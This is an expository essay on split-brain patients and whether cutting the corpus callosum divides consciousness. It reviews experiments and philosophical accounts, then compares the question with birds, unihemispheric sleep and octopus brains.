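Epileptic seizures usually begin in one hemisphere. In severe epilepsy they often spread to the other, and the person may lose consciousness and collapse. Surgeons hoped that cutting the corpus callosum would keep a seizure on one side. The surgeon van Wagenen tried this around 1940, on 28 patients according to one later count. The neurologist Andrew Akelaitis tested van Wagenen's patients and found almost nothing wrong. According to *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, the surgeon probably didn't cut the whole corpus callosum, and Akelaitis had no way of testing one hemisphere at a time.

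Roger Sperry and Ronald Myers worked out how to do that with animals in the 1950s. Cutting an animal's corpus callosum had seemed to make little difference, because each eye sends signals to both hemispheres. Myers therefore also cut the optic chiasm, where some fibres from each eye change sides, so that each eye served only one hemisphere. An animal could then learn to choose an O over an X with one eye and the reverse with the other, without the two lessons interfering.

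In 1962 the surgeon Philip Vogel operated on Bill Jenkins, the first patient in the modern research. Vogel cut the corpus callosum and several smaller bundles that also join the hemispheres. Surgeons who treated later groups of patients left some of these smaller bundles in place. None of these surgeons divided the brainstem, so the hemispheres of a "split" brain have never been completely separate.

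### One trial, step by step

In people, experimenters leave the optic chiasm intact and rely on how the eyes connect to the brain. When someone stares at a dot, information from everything to the left of the dot goes first to the right hemisphere, whichever eye it enters, and information from everything to the right goes first to the left hemisphere. Each hemisphere also receives most of the detailed touch signals from the opposite hand and has most of the control over that hand's fingers. Speech usually comes from the left hemisphere alone.

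*The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (Bayne, 2008) describes a typical trial. A patient looks at the middle of a screen, and the experimenter flashes "key" on the left and "ring" on the right, too briefly for her eyes to move. Information about "key" reaches her right hemisphere, and information about "ring" reaches her left. Most people would read "key-ring", because their corpus callosum shares both words between the hemispheres.

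When the experimenter asks the patient what she saw, her left hemisphere produces the answer, "ring". The experimenter then asks her to choose a matching picture with her left hand, which her right hemisphere controls. She may pick out a key and ignore pictures of a ring and a key-ring, so neither answer uses both words.

In a similar experiment by Sperry, a dollar sign appeared on the left and a question mark on the right. The patient said he had seen a question mark. With his eyes closed, he drew a dollar sign with his left hand, then said without hesitation that he had drawn the question mark. He corrected himself when he opened his eyes, because seeing the drawing gave his left hemisphere the information his right hemisphere had used to make it.

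Hardly anyone would object to describing the trial purely in terms of where information went. It is also natural to say that his right hemisphere saw the dollar sign and his left hemisphere didn't know about it, but philosophers disagree about whether this is true. Schechter points out that it is controversial because it treats each hemisphere as something that can see and know.

Experimenters also have to watch for *cross-cueing*, in which one hemisphere passes information to the other through the patient's behaviour. For example, if "cat" appears on the left, a patient might use his left hand to trace the letters on the back of his right hand, where his left hemisphere can feel them.

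### What the right hemisphere can do

Neurologists used to think that the right hemisphere couldn't understand language, because damage to the left hemisphere can destroy a person's ability to read or follow speech. In his Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres*, Sperry (1981) recalls how surprising the split-brain results were. Using their left hands, patients could point to the object that matched a word on the left of a screen, find "a measuring instrument" by touch, and spell short words with cut-out letters. When the experimenters questioned them aloud, the patients seemed to know nothing about these answers. The results contradicted accepted opinion so strongly that Joseph Bogen, a neurosurgeon who worked with Sperry and his student Michael Gazzaniga, took his name off the group's first papers on language.

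Later tests used a special contact lens that let patients study a picture for longer with one hemisphere. With the right hemisphere, they recognised themselves among other portraits, reacted appropriately to pictures of relatives and politicians, and seemed to understand why people buy fire insurance. Sperry concluded that each hemisphere had its own perceptions, memories and ideas, which the other had no access to.

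Emotion was an exception. If a picture upset or amused a patient, the feeling quickly affected both hemispheres, apparently through the brainstem. Patients could use the mood of a picture they couldn't name to help guess what it showed.

Outside the laboratory, the patients seemed ordinary. Sperry says that after six months to a year most could get through a routine medical examination without anyone noticing the operation. A few complained that the left hand sometimes undid a shirt they were trying to button, much as an anarchic hand does.

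Gazzaniga studied how patients explain what their left hand has done. In a test from the 1970s, he and Joseph LeDoux flashed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. The patient then chose related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere apparently had no information about the snow, so it produced a reason that fitted the information it had. Gazzaniga called the process behind such explanations the *interpreter*.

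Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, describe a patient, TJ, who couldn't arrange four blocks into a square with her right hand. After some effort, she said that something was wrong with her vision. She then copied most of the patterns quickly and accurately with her left hand.

A fluent explanation of an action can be wrong, but that doesn't mean a second mind began the action. In Fourneret and Jeannerod's drawing task, people with intact brains were also wrong about what their hands had done. The split-brain cases are more unusual because the information the speaker lacks is elsewhere in the brain and can guide a sensible answer to a question.

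### Specialised halves and disconnected halves

Human hemispheres are better at different tasks, which is called *hemispheric specialisation*. The left leads in language. According to Sperry, the right is better at recognising faces, telling musical chords apart and judging the size of a circle from a small arc. His colleague Jerre Levy proposed that the left hemisphere works analytically, one step at a time, while the right deals with spatial wholes. Sperry warned that it is "very easy to run wild" with this idea. He said that in a normal brain the hemispheres work closely together, and one does not switch off while the other is active.

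Two of Bekir and colleagues' patients show the difference between specialisation, which is about which hemisphere does a job, and disconnection, which is about whether the hemispheres can share the results. Surgeons left a small piece of BT's corpus callosum in place. His left hemisphere handles language, but he can name objects in his left hand because the information reaches that hemisphere. Surgeons cut all of NR's corpus callosum. He could follow spoken instructions and copy block patterns with either hand, perhaps because each hemisphere can do both jobs, though he had also practised similar exercises. But when someone touched a finger on one hand, he couldn't reliably show the same place on the other.

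The right hemisphere can read after the operation, but it can't read for someone whose left hemisphere is damaged. Sperry explained this difference with the idea that the specialised halves work as a unit. He suggested that when they are still connected, the damaged half disrupts the whole system and suppresses what the other could do by itself. Critics thought that years of epilepsy might have shifted some language into split-brain patients' right hemispheres. On either explanation, an ordinary person's right hemisphere doesn't read independently of the left.

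### How much still crosses

In *Split brain*, Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) found that two split-brain patients could respond to something on the left without using the left hand, which textbooks have long said is impossible. Scans confirmed that each patient's corpus callosum was completely cut. The patients couldn't compare things on opposite sides of the visual field, but they knew when something had appeared anywhere in it, and they identified it and its location well above chance. They could do this with either hand or in words, including on trials when they felt confident. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver.

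In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018) offer three other explanations. The patients had had years to get good at cross-cueing, perhaps through eye or face movements too small to see. Structures beneath the cortex might carry rough information about where something is. And each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side, so the right hemisphere may have moved the right hand itself.

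There is good evidence that cross-cueing can happen. A patient known as LB could name any digit from 2 to 9 that appeared on his left, but he took longer for larger digits. He said he counted silently until a number stood out. Reaction times can therefore reveal cross-cueing. Pinto's team found no significant delay when patients pointed to a location, but Volz and colleagues note that the team didn't report reaction times for spoken answers, where a delay would be most informative.

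Each hemisphere's control of the hand on its own side can also make the two hemispheres look more connected than they are. When the patient JW saw "bow" on one side and "arrow" on the other, his left hand drew a bow and arrow. But when he saw "hot" and "dog", he drew a fire and then a dog on top of the fire. He never drew a hot dog. The hemispheres seem to have taken turns using the same hand, without either having the combined idea.

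Volz and colleagues think that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness, partly because of a visual search experiment. Patients found a target about twice as fast when the experimenters spread the items over both sides of the screen, as if each hemisphere were searching its own half. People with intact brains were no faster with this layout. The result is good evidence for two simultaneous searches, but those searches could be unconscious, and ordinary brains run many unconscious processes in parallel.

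de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, are unusual because the twelve of them include Pinto, Volz, Bayne and Schechter, who disagree about the answer. They agree that most patients can't compare shapes or objects across the middle of the visual field. Yet patients can usually tell whether two lines on opposite sides would meet, and can see a dot "jump" from one side to the other. Every patient tested could detect and locate things anywhere in view. Some of those who said in early experiments that they saw "nothing" on the left may have meant that they couldn't identify it.

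In *Visual integration across fixation*, another patient, DDC, was very poor at matching things on opposite sides of his visual field but felt confident about his answers. He could combine information from the two sides when the task forced him to work slowly and deliberately. The paper attributes this to a slow, conscious route between the hemispheres. Cross-cueing would also be slow, so this one patient's success doesn't show what the route is.

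De Haan and colleagues conclude that there is not yet enough evidence to say whether split-brain surgery divides consciousness. They suggest asking patients to choose freely among four options, imagining something different for each, and using a brain scanner to read the choice from each hemisphere. Unrelated choices would make it harder to believe in a single mind. Matching choices would be weaker evidence, because two minds with the same memories and habits might often choose alike.

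### A patient with one centimetre left

Bekir and colleagues compared BT with three patients whose corpus callosum had been cut completely. Surgeons had meant BT's operation to be as extensive, but for technical reasons they left about a centimetre intact at the back, in a part called the splenium. The splenium is best known for carrying visual information, so the researchers expected BT to pass the visual tests and fail the others, but he passed them all.

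| Test that needs both hemispheres | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say how many fingers are visible on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | no result |
| Show on one hand where the other was touched | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

TJ's touch results are the most convincing. When she could answer with the hand that had been touched, she was right 26 times out of 26. When she had to answer with the other hand, she was right 4 times out of 30, although guessing among four fingers should have given her 7 or 8. So she could feel a touch on either hand and point to it with that hand, but couldn't use it to guide the other hand.

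The small numbers make some of the other comparisons weak. NR named three of five objects with his left hand, which counted as a failure because it fell just short of statistical significance. BT also had almost six years to recover from surgery before he was tested, whereas the others had between six months and three years. The extra time probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since earlier patients still showed disconnection many years after a complete cut. But nobody tested BT soon after his operation, so his brain may have needed years to make such good use of the remaining fibres. Some similar patients have shown partial disconnection when tested within months of surgery.

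Santander and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found supporting evidence in brain scans. According to Bekir and colleagues, BT's hemispheres were active together much as in people with an intact corpus callosum. Fernandez (2025) goes further in the university's announcement, *New findings in split-brain science*, saying that minimal connections can "unify consciousness". The behavioural tests show that BT can use information from either side in speech and action, which is evidence of access unity but doesn't establish that consciousness is unified.

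Bekir and colleagues also present their three other patients as evidence against Pinto's conclusion. The touch results count against the idea that a patient can respond to anything with either hand. The test with fingers in view addresses that idea less directly because patients always answered aloud, and the researchers acknowledge that they should also have patients answer with the left hand.

Behaviour doesn't become more divided in proportion to how much a surgeon cuts, which may be the most important result for counting minds. BT lost most of his corpus callosum and passed every test, while patients who lost only slightly more did badly. Bekir and colleagues suggest there may be a threshold below which the remaining fibres can't support recovery. We therefore can't estimate how divided a brain is just by measuring how much of the connection is missing.

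### Schechter's case for two subjects

Schechter argues that some split-brain patients contain two subjects of experience. Her argument has four main steps:

1. Both hemispheres of a split-brain patient have experiences associated with them.
2. The experiences associated with each hemisphere are unified with one another.
3. They are not unified with the experiences associated with the other hemisphere.
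4. Two separately unified sets of experiences belong to two subjects.

She thinks this is true of at least four patients, including JW and LB, but probably not of NG, whose hemispheres seem less independent.

#### Can half a brain have experiences?

Some scientists once thought that only the left hemisphere was conscious, because only it could speak. Bayne replies that, by this reasoning, young children and adults who lose their language after a stroke would also be unconscious. A more careful sceptic could compare the right hemisphere with the automatic processes that guide a reaching hand. Those processes adjust movements, but the right hemisphere can recognise relatives, match words to objects and choose sensible answers.

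People who live with one hemisphere provide further support for the view that the right hemisphere of a split-brain patient has conscious experience. In a *hemispherectomy*, a surgeon removes or disconnects most of one hemisphere, usually in a child with severe epilepsy. Wafa (2026) notes in *Hemispheric disparity theory* that these patients have a full and unified conscious experience. If the right hemisphere can support a person's experience on its own, it would be odd for it to support none in a split-brain patient, where it can still perceive, remember and respond.

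The remaining half of a child's brain can reorganise itself, which weakens this argument. The *Wada procedure* avoids that problem. A doctor injects a sedative into an artery that supplies one side of the brain, which disables much of that hemisphere for a few minutes while the patient stays awake. Doctors use it mainly to find which side handles language, as they did with all four of Bekir's patients before surgery. Wafa cites it as evidence that some conscious experience continues with one hemisphere anaesthetised. When the drug affects the left side, however, patients often can't speak, so it is harder to know what they experience.

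Neither case shows that both hemispheres have their own experiences at the same time. In 1844 the physician Arthur Wigan argued that everyone has two minds, one in each hemisphere, because people who had lost nearly a whole hemisphere carried on fairly well. But even if one hemisphere is enough for a mind, an intact brain may still have only one. Some worms survive as two animals when cut in half, although each was a single animal before the cut.

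A hemisphere may also be too isolated to have experiences. In a *hemispherotomy*, the surgeon disconnects a hemisphere but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. De Haan and colleagues suggested that such patients might help researchers study consciousness in a separated hemisphere. In 2025 Michele Colombo and colleagues reported recordings from ten children who had had this operation. While the children were awake, the isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep. The isolated half was therefore unlikely to be having experiences, although this inference relies on a pattern that scientists identified in people with whole brains.

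This is less of a problem for Schechter than it may seem, because a hemispherotomy also cuts the hemisphere off from the senses and from the deeper structures that help keep the cortex awake. A split-brain patient's right hemisphere keeps both kinds of connection and is clearly awake enough to answer questions. But the recordings do show that a large amount of living human cortex isn't enough by itself. They also give critics of the third step a reason to point to the deeper structures that a split-brain patient's hemispheres still share.

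#### Unity on each side, and division between them

The second step is plausible because each hemisphere can combine different kinds of information. With the right hemisphere, a patient can read a word and find the matching object by touch. But people with intact brains sometimes fail to combine information too. In one experiment, people had to press a key quickly if they saw a certain letter among others that made it hard to see. They often pressed the correct key and immediately apologised for making a mistake. If every such failure marked a boundary between subjects, ordinary people would contain several subjects. A defender of Schechter can reply that these failures are brief, while a split-brain patient's occur whenever a task depends on certain kinds of information crossing between the hemispheres.

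The third step is the most disputed. One argument for it is that if the patient had unified experiences of "key" and "ring", she would also experience both words together, and nothing she says or does suggests that she does. One objection is that a good deal of information still crosses between the hemispheres. NG couldn't match a pattern she felt with her right hand to one she saw on the left, but she could match one she felt with her left hand to one she saw on the right, even though those also go to opposite hemispheres.

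Schechter's answer depends on how the halves affect each other. When a patient's left hemisphere gets information about a drawing through his eyes, the interaction is indirect, and two people can influence each other that way without sharing a mind. She argues that interaction inside the brain is too limited to make the halves one thinker, and that it isn't the main reason patients behave so normally. This is a good reply to examples of cross-cueing. It is less convincing for emotion, which seems to spread inside the brain and which most people would consider an important part of experience.

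#### From two sets of experiences to two subjects

The fourth step is partly a matter of definition, because it depends on whether "subject" means a unified set of experiences or the whole human being. Schechter gives the claim more substance by arguing that each hemisphere is also associated with an agent that has its own intentions.

Everyday life seems to count against the view that a split-brain patient has two agents, because two agents in one body should get in each other's way. Their shared past and usually shared view of the world may partly explain why they rarely do. Bayne doubts that this is enough, since the hemispheres may differ in what they notice and how they think, and people with the same information often act differently. The occasional struggle over a shirt button suggests some conflict, but much less than we might expect from two agents.

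Patients also think of themselves as one person. Schechter accepts this and says that neither hemisphere seems able to recognise the other as someone else. She concludes that the two subjects are parts of a single person, which means giving up the ordinary assumption that each person has exactly one mind, at least for these patients.

### One stream that changes sides

Bayne defends a different account, which he calls the *switch model* and bases on work by Levy. Levy and her colleagues showed patients faces made from halves of two different faces and asked them to name or point to the one they had seen. The patients nearly always gave one answer, and nothing in their words or expressions suggested that the other hemisphere disagreed. Levy later reasoned that if both hemispheres had consciously seen a face, there should have been some sign of disagreement.

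On the switch model, consciousness moves between the hemispheres as attention shifts. The patient in the "key" and "ring" trial experiences "ring" when her left hemisphere is active and "key" when her right hemisphere is, but never both at once, so her experience is unified at each moment. Other experiments suggest that the hemispheres compete for attention. Six patients could report a stimulus on either side when it appeared alone, but when stimuli appeared on both sides, they often missed those on one side.

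If the contents of experience change so suddenly, patients should notice, but they rarely mention it. Bayne suggests that the operation may also impair their ability to notice. As a comparison, he cites a study in which patients with neglect described a square in Milan as they imagined standing in it. They left out the buildings on their left. When they imagined facing the other way, they named those buildings and left out the ones they had described before, and the contradiction didn't trouble them.

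The switch model also implies that the inactive hemisphere does a lot without consciousness. It has to retain "key" until the left hand can respond, and in the search experiment it apparently has to look for a target. That is awkward for Bayne, who argues that the right hemisphere's abilities are too sophisticated for it never to be conscious. He could say that it does only its simpler work while consciousness is in the other hemisphere, but researchers would have to test that.

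### One experience that nobody can report

Bayne and Chalmers earlier suggested that the patient might experience "key" and "ring" together without being able to use them together. They compared this with experiments by George Sperling, who briefly showed people a grid of letters. People could name only a few letters from the whole grid, but if a tone indicated a row immediately afterwards, they could name most of the letters in that row, so they seemed to have seen more than they could report.

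By 2008 Bayne had found two problems with the comparison. Sperling's participants said they had seen more letters than they could name, but split-brain patients don't say anything like that. A limit on how much someone can report also wouldn't explain why the patient can say "ring" but not "key", since neither word is harder to say. The two experiences could still be unified, but we have no particular reason to believe they are if their unity makes no difference to what the patient says or does.

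### Partly unified experience

The philosopher Michael Lockwood suggested that a patient's experiences might be only partly unified. Suppose the patient sees "key", sees "ring" and feels anxious. Call these experiences *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃. Seeing "key" could be unified with the anxiety, and so could seeing "ring", without the two being unified with each other:

*E*₁ is unified with *E*₃, and *E*₂ is unified with *E*₃, but *E*₁ is not unified with *E*₂.

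Unity would then be like nearness. A house can be near a shop, and the shop near a school, without the house being near the school. Most people assume unity is more like being the same height, where the third relation must follow from the first two.

This view fits the experiments better than two sealed-off streams do, because it allows for shared emotion without shared words. Bayne objects that we can't make sense of what having such a mind would be like. We can't imagine being a bat either, but we can understand the idea that being a bat feels like something. He thinks it is much harder to understand how anyone could experience the anxiety together with each word but not experience all three together.

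Someone who believes in two streams of consciousness could say that each contains a similar feeling of anxiety. Bayne argues against such duplicates, since philosophers usually tell experiences apart by their content, when they occur and who has them. But this gives us a reason to reject duplicates only if we already believe that the patient is one subject, because two subjects could each have their own anxiety.

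### Two streams only in the laboratory

Charles Marks and Michael Tye held that patients normally have one stream of consciousness, which divides in two during experiments. This explains why patients seem divided when an experimenter flashes a different word to each hemisphere, but ordinary when they are making dinner.

It is hard to see how walking into a laboratory could split a patient's consciousness. Bayne points out that the connections in the patient's brain are the same there as at home, and that difficult tasks don't normally split anyone's consciousness. Marks and Tye might reply that brain activity can change even when the connections don't. At home, both eyes and both hands constantly give the hemispheres matching information, and an experiment deliberately removes it. But two people watching the same film also receive matching information, and their experiences don't merge. Marks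 and Tye would still need to explain why matching activity would produce a single stream of consciousness inside one head.

### No whole number of minds

In 1971 Nagel considered whether a split-brain patient has one mind, two minds, or one mind that sometimes becomes two, and found every answer unacceptable. The patient seemed too divided in experiments to have one mind, and too unified in the rest of life to have two. He suggested that the patient has no whole number of minds. De Haan and colleagues give "one and a half" perspectives as an example of what this might mean, but it could also mean that the patient's minds can't be counted.

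Schechter agrees that no patient is a perfectly clear case of two minds. She still thinks some patients are best described as having two, because the experiments suggest two well-organised systems with weaker links between them rather than one disorganised mind. Nagel's view may be more attractive for patients like NG, who are harder to classify as having either one mind or two.

Some theories of consciousness imply that a split-brain patient must have a definite number of conscious subjects. *Integrated information theory* uses a quantity called φ to measure how far a system works as a whole, and holds that a conscious subject exists where φ is at a local maximum. If φ is higher in each hemisphere than in the whole brain, there are two subjects. If surgeons could reconnect the fibres a few at a time, φ would eventually become higher in the whole brain than in either hemisphere, and there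 would be one subject. The number could therefore change abruptly after a very small change in the brain.

BT seems completely unified with only a centimetre of corpus callosum, but this may not be evidence of such a sudden change. He may pass simple tests as soon as enough information crosses between his hemispheres to answer them, even if the unity of his experience depends on how much crosses. Harder tests, especially of abilities that depend on the front of the brain, could show whether he is still partly disconnected.

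## Animals whose two brain halves are naturally less connected

Because birds have no corpus callosum, Birch and colleagues ask whether every bird might be a pair of closely cooperating conscious subjects. If weak connections between the hemispheres were enough to make two subjects, a pigeon should be at least as good an example as a patient whose brain was intact for decades before surgery. But birds have had millions of years to adapt to this arrangement, so they may be a poor match for patients who lost their connections suddenly, through surgery.

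### Learning with one eye and using the other

A bird's optic nerves cross over almost completely, so each eye sends information mainly to the opposite hemisphere. An experimenter can cover one eye, teach the bird to peck at one of two patterns, and then move the cover to the other eye. If the bird still chooses correctly, the other hemisphere must have had access to some of what the bird learned. Researchers call this *interocular transfer*.

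For about a century, experiments have given conflicting results on whether birds can transfer what they learn with one eye to the other. Jiménez Ortega, Stoppa and colleagues (2008), in *Limits of intraocular and interocular transfer in pigeons*, trace the first experiment to Wolfgang Köhler in 1917. His chickens learned to tell two sheets of grey paper apart with one eye, and could then do it with the other. The sheets lay flat at ground level. In another experiment, which used an upright screen, the birds showed no transfer. Levine later made pigeons jump from a perch to one of two platforms. If they chose the wrong one, it collapsed and dropped them into a net. His pigeons showed transfer when the patterns were below their heads, but not when the patterns were in front of them.

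Catania (1965), in *Interocular Transfer of Discriminations in the Pigeon*, found that every lesson transferred from one eye to the other, even when he had previously taught the bird the opposite lesson with the other eye. He suspected that Levine's birds had failed because of how much training they had received, or because their posture had blocked their view. But in a thesis, Graves kept training pigeons on a jumping stand long after they had learned the task and still found no transfer.

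Whether a pigeon transfers a lesson from one eye to the other may depend partly on where the image falls on the retina. One area, the "red field", covers the view forward and down and guides pecking. The "yellow field" covers the rest of what the eye sees. Pigeons tend to transfer lessons between the two red fields but not between the two yellow ones. It also matters where the bird has to respond. In one experiment, pigeons transferred perfectly when they pecked the pattern itself, and not at all when they had to peck a different key. Neither explanation accounts for another study, in which pigeons transferred a task when the reward was food but not when it was heat.

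Jiménez Ortega and colleagues tested the yellow fields in pigeons that were free to walk. Each bird went back and forth between two feeders and pecked one of two keys, depending on which shape appeared on a screen. The researchers started with the screen in front of the bird and gradually moved it to one side. They then tested the bird with the screen on the other side, where the other eye would see it. In ten unrewarded trials on each side, eight pigeons averaged 85% correct on the side they had trained on and 56% on the new side, where guessing would give 50%. One of the eight transferred perfectly. None of the other seven had relearned the task after 800 more trials, and two still hadn't after 5,760.

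These seven birds look very much like split-brain patients, but a failure to transfer isn't enough to show that there are two subjects. The same birds had trouble earlier, when the screen moved from the front to the side and the shape passed from one part of an eye's view to another. When the screen reached 45 degrees, their accuracy fell to 58%, and they needed about 300 trials to recover, compared with about 140 at earlier positions. The researchers think the image had crossed from the red field into the yellow, which relies more on a different visual pathway. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that a single hemisphere contains two subjects.

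The transfer that does happen must use some route other than a corpus callosum. *Interocular Transfer in Parallel Visual Pathways in Pigeons* reports that damage to one of the two main visual pathways, on either side of the brain, abolished transfer, while damage to the other pathway did not.

### Two halves of a ranking

In *Natural split-brain?*, Xiao and Güntürkün (2009) make a good case for comparing birds with split-brain patients. They trained eight pigeons, with both eyes open, to peck a left-hand key if stripes moved down, a right-hand key if they moved up and a top key if they stayed still. This took 50 to 90 sessions. The birds then practised for ten sessions with each eye alone. By the end they scored 87.5% with both eyes, 54% with the right eye and 39.6% with the left.

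In later tests with only the left eye open, the birds nearly always pecked the left-hand key, however the stripes moved. Doing this in training would have scored about 43%, because three of the seven kinds of trial ended with the stripes moving down. So the birds seem to have been unable to use the rule with only the left eye, although they had learned it with both eyes open. Xiao and Güntürkün conclude that the memory was in the left hemisphere, and that the right hemisphere couldn't access it without a corpus callosum.

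The missing corpus callosum can't be the whole explanation, because pigeons transfer other lessons between hemispheres without one. Xiao and Güntürkün accept that transfer depends partly on the task, and note that in split-brain patients, too, simple category information can cross between the hemispheres when more elaborate knowledge can't.

In *It takes two to tango*, Manns, Krause and Gao (2017) tested whether pigeons could combine two lessons, one learned with each eye, which is a harder test than transferring one. They used five colours of aquarium grit, *A* to *E*, and buried a grain of maize under the correct colour in each pair. With one eye, a pigeon learned to choose *A* over *B* and *B* over *C*; with the other, *C* over *D* and *D* over *E*. Training took 82 days on average, and the 27 birds finished at about 92% correct.

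The researchers then offered *B* and *D* together for the first time. A pigeon that had put the lessons together would have the ranking

*A* > *B* > *C* > *D* > *E*

and should choose *B*. A hemisphere with only the first lesson has no obvious reason to do so, since *B* was the middle colour of its three and *D* is new. A hemisphere with only the second lesson is in the same position, with *D* as the middle colour and *B* as the new one. So it is hard to explain a preference for *B* as two separate hemispheres each casting a vote.

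The pigeons followed the ranking when both eyes were open, but generally not when they could use only one. With one eye, they could still choose correctly in some pairs they had learned with the other, mainly *A* and *B* or *D* and *E*. They had more trouble with pairs that included *C*, which had been the wrong choice for one eye and the right choice for the other. In an earlier study described in Live Science's *Pirate-Eye Pigeons Reveal How the Brain Talks to Itself*, all the pigeons recognised familiar colour pairs with either eye.

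This is good evidence of access unity in pigeons that have both eyes open, as they normally do. In one respect, the pigeons did better than the split-brain patient JW, who never combined "hot" and "dog" into a hot dog. The comparison is a little unfair, since the pigeons had months of training and JW saw each word only briefly.

### Are birds natural split brains?

Veit, Browning and colleagues (2025) think that Birch and colleagues' comparison of birds with split-brain patients "has been overstated". Their paper, *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, reviews research on crows, jays and their relatives. The psychologist Nicola Clayton belongs to both groups, so they aren't opposed camps.

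One of Veit and colleagues' reasons is that the lower parts of a bird's brain, which make up a large share of the whole, are connected across the midline. Rogers (2021), in *Brain Lateralization and Cognitive Capacity*, lists three of the connecting bundles, or *commissures*, and adds that some signals from each eye cross back to the hemisphere on the same side. Defenders of the comparison could reply that the lower parts of a split-brain patient's brain are connected too. But an ordinary chick's brain can't be completely split already, because surgery can split it further. When researchers cut two commissures in chicks, the chicks pecked at a small red bead much more with the right eye open than with the left. Chicks with intact commissures showed no such difference.

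The second reason is that the hemispheres exchange a lot of information, even though one usually dominates in a given task. The experiment with coloured grit supports this, and Xiao and Güntürkün's experiment shows that the exchange has limits.

Veit and colleagues also say that connections between the two sides of the brain increased as both birds and mammals evolved. Birds probably have more unified experience than their theropod dinosaur ancestors did. Veit and colleagues therefore suggest that living reptiles would be a better place to look for divided experience.

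This is the weakest of their reasons. A bird's brain could be better connected than a dinosaur's and still be divided enough to contain two subjects. In *How to Live in the Moment*, de Weerd and Dung (2025) criticise Veit's earlier work for treating evolutionary history as a foundation for claims about consciousness. They argue that the main evidence must come from humans and other living animals, because our ideas about how consciousness evolved depend on what we know about it now. By that standard, an experiment on transfer between a pigeon's eyes should count for more than the pigeon's ancestry. The suggestion about reptiles is still useful because researchers could run the same experiments on lizards.

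Veit and colleagues think corvids may have partial unity, which Lockwood suggested for split-brain patients. They argue that this could help an animal with eyes on the sides of its head, because one eye could watch for predators while the other looked for food. They also cite a recent finding that crows' control of voluntary visual attention is lateralised. They regard this as better evidence than a difference in simple vision, because high-level processes are more likely to involve consciousness.

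But a division of labour isn't the same as partial unity, since language is heavily lateralised in people whose experience seems completely unified. To support partial unity, researchers would need to find information in each hemisphere that a bird can combine with something shared, such as fear, but can't combine with information in the other hemisphere. Veit and colleagues themselves mention a reason to doubt partial unity, which is that an animal that weighs many different things against one another, such as hunger against danger, probably brings them together somewhere.

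Based on anatomy, Birch and colleagues tentatively rank experience as most unified in mammals, less so in birds and least in cephalopods. They say more detailed evidence may overturn this ranking. The patient BT passed every test with one centimetre of corpus callosum left, which is a reason to take their warning seriously.

### Sleeping with half a brain

Dolphins, some seals and various birds can sleep with one hemisphere at a time. Electrodes record the large, slow waves of deep sleep on one side of the brain and the faster, smaller waves of wakefulness on the other. The eye opposite the sleeping hemisphere is usually closed.

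While one hemisphere sleeps, a dolphin keeps swimming and comes up to breathe. A fur seal floating on its side can keep paddling with one flipper, but on land it often sleeps with both hemispheres. In 1999 Niels Rattenborg and two colleagues reported that mallards at the ends of a row slept with one hemisphere more often than those in the middle, and tended to keep the eye facing away from the group open. So at least some of these animals can adjust how they sleep to the danger they are in.

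Birch and colleagues think one-sided sleep suggests, but does not prove, that an animal has more than one stream of consciousness. Veit and colleagues imagine an animal that dreams with one part of its brain while another part watches its surroundings. It would be very hard to describe that as a single unified experience. But one-sided sleep is slow-wave sleep, and people woken from slow-wave sleep often report no experience. If the sleeping hemisphere has no experiences, the animal has one stream while half its brain sleeps, and we can't infer from its sleep how many it has when it is fully awake.

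One-sided sleep shows that half a brain can be enough to keep an animal awake and behaving sensibly. The Wada procedure, in which doctors sedate one hemisphere of a patient's brain, suggests the same about people, and nobody takes it to show that every patient has two minds. Recordings of one-sided sleep would look the same whether a single subject relied on each hemisphere in turn or two subjects took turns being awake.

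One-sided sleep isn't a good measure of how disconnected a brain is. Dolphins and seals have a corpus callosum, the main connection between the hemispheres, so its absence can't explain why their hemispheres can sleep separately. However, a dolphin's corpus callosum is small for the size of its brain.

A more informative test would be to teach an animal something while one hemisphere was asleep, then test it when only that hemisphere was awake. If the animal remembered, the hemispheres would have to share memories at some point, perhaps when both were awake. If it never remembered, even after hours with both hemispheres awake, we would have better reason to think that the division lasted beyond sleep.

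### The two sides of an octopus

Each of an octopus's eyes sends signals to a large optic lobe on its own side. Mather (2021), in *The Case for Octopus Consciousness*, describes the division of labour between the left and right sides as one challenge to the unity of the animal's mind, separate from the arms' control over themselves.

In studies that Mather cites, Ruth Byrne and her colleagues found that individual octopuses tended to favour either their left or their right eye, with no overall preference across the group. They also found that the eye an octopus was using strongly influenced which arm it chose. The octopus may be reaching with an arm near the eye that sees the target, which doesn't require its two sides to have separate minds.

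Martin Wells tested whether octopuses could use what they had seen with one eye when they came to rely more on the other. An octopus saw a crab, went down a corridor from which it couldn't see the crab, and then had to turn the right way to reach it. If one eye saw the crab and the other guided the turn, information had to pass between them. In *Short-Term Learning and Interocular Transfer in Detour Experiments with Octopuses* (1967), Wells reported that octopuses made as many wrong turns as right ones if they spent too long in the corridor, whether he had shut them in or they had explored slowly.

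Wells also removed the vertical lobe, a part of the upper brain involved in memory. The octopuses then made more mistakes, especially on slow runs, and more often failed to finish. He concluded that a failure to transfer information between the eyes was not the cause. An animal may make a mistake in a task that involves both eyes because it has forgotten where the crab was, so a mistake doesn't always show that its two sides are disconnected.

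In other experiments, Wells and J. Z. Young cut octopuses' brains down the middle and trained the animals by touch. They offered a rough or a smooth object to the arms on one side and taught each octopus to take only one kind. They hung the object on a nylon line and snatched it away as it passed under the web between the arms, so that the untrained side wouldn't touch it.

Half of the brain seems to be enough for an octopus to learn a simple lesson by touch. When Wells and Young combined the results for octopuses trained to take smooth objects and those trained to take rough ones, animals relying on half of a divided brain improved at about the same rate as intact animals. The divided animals had at first seemed to learn more slowly when trained to take smooth objects, but Wells and Young later found that the operation itself made octopuses slightly more inclined to take rough objects, even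 before training.

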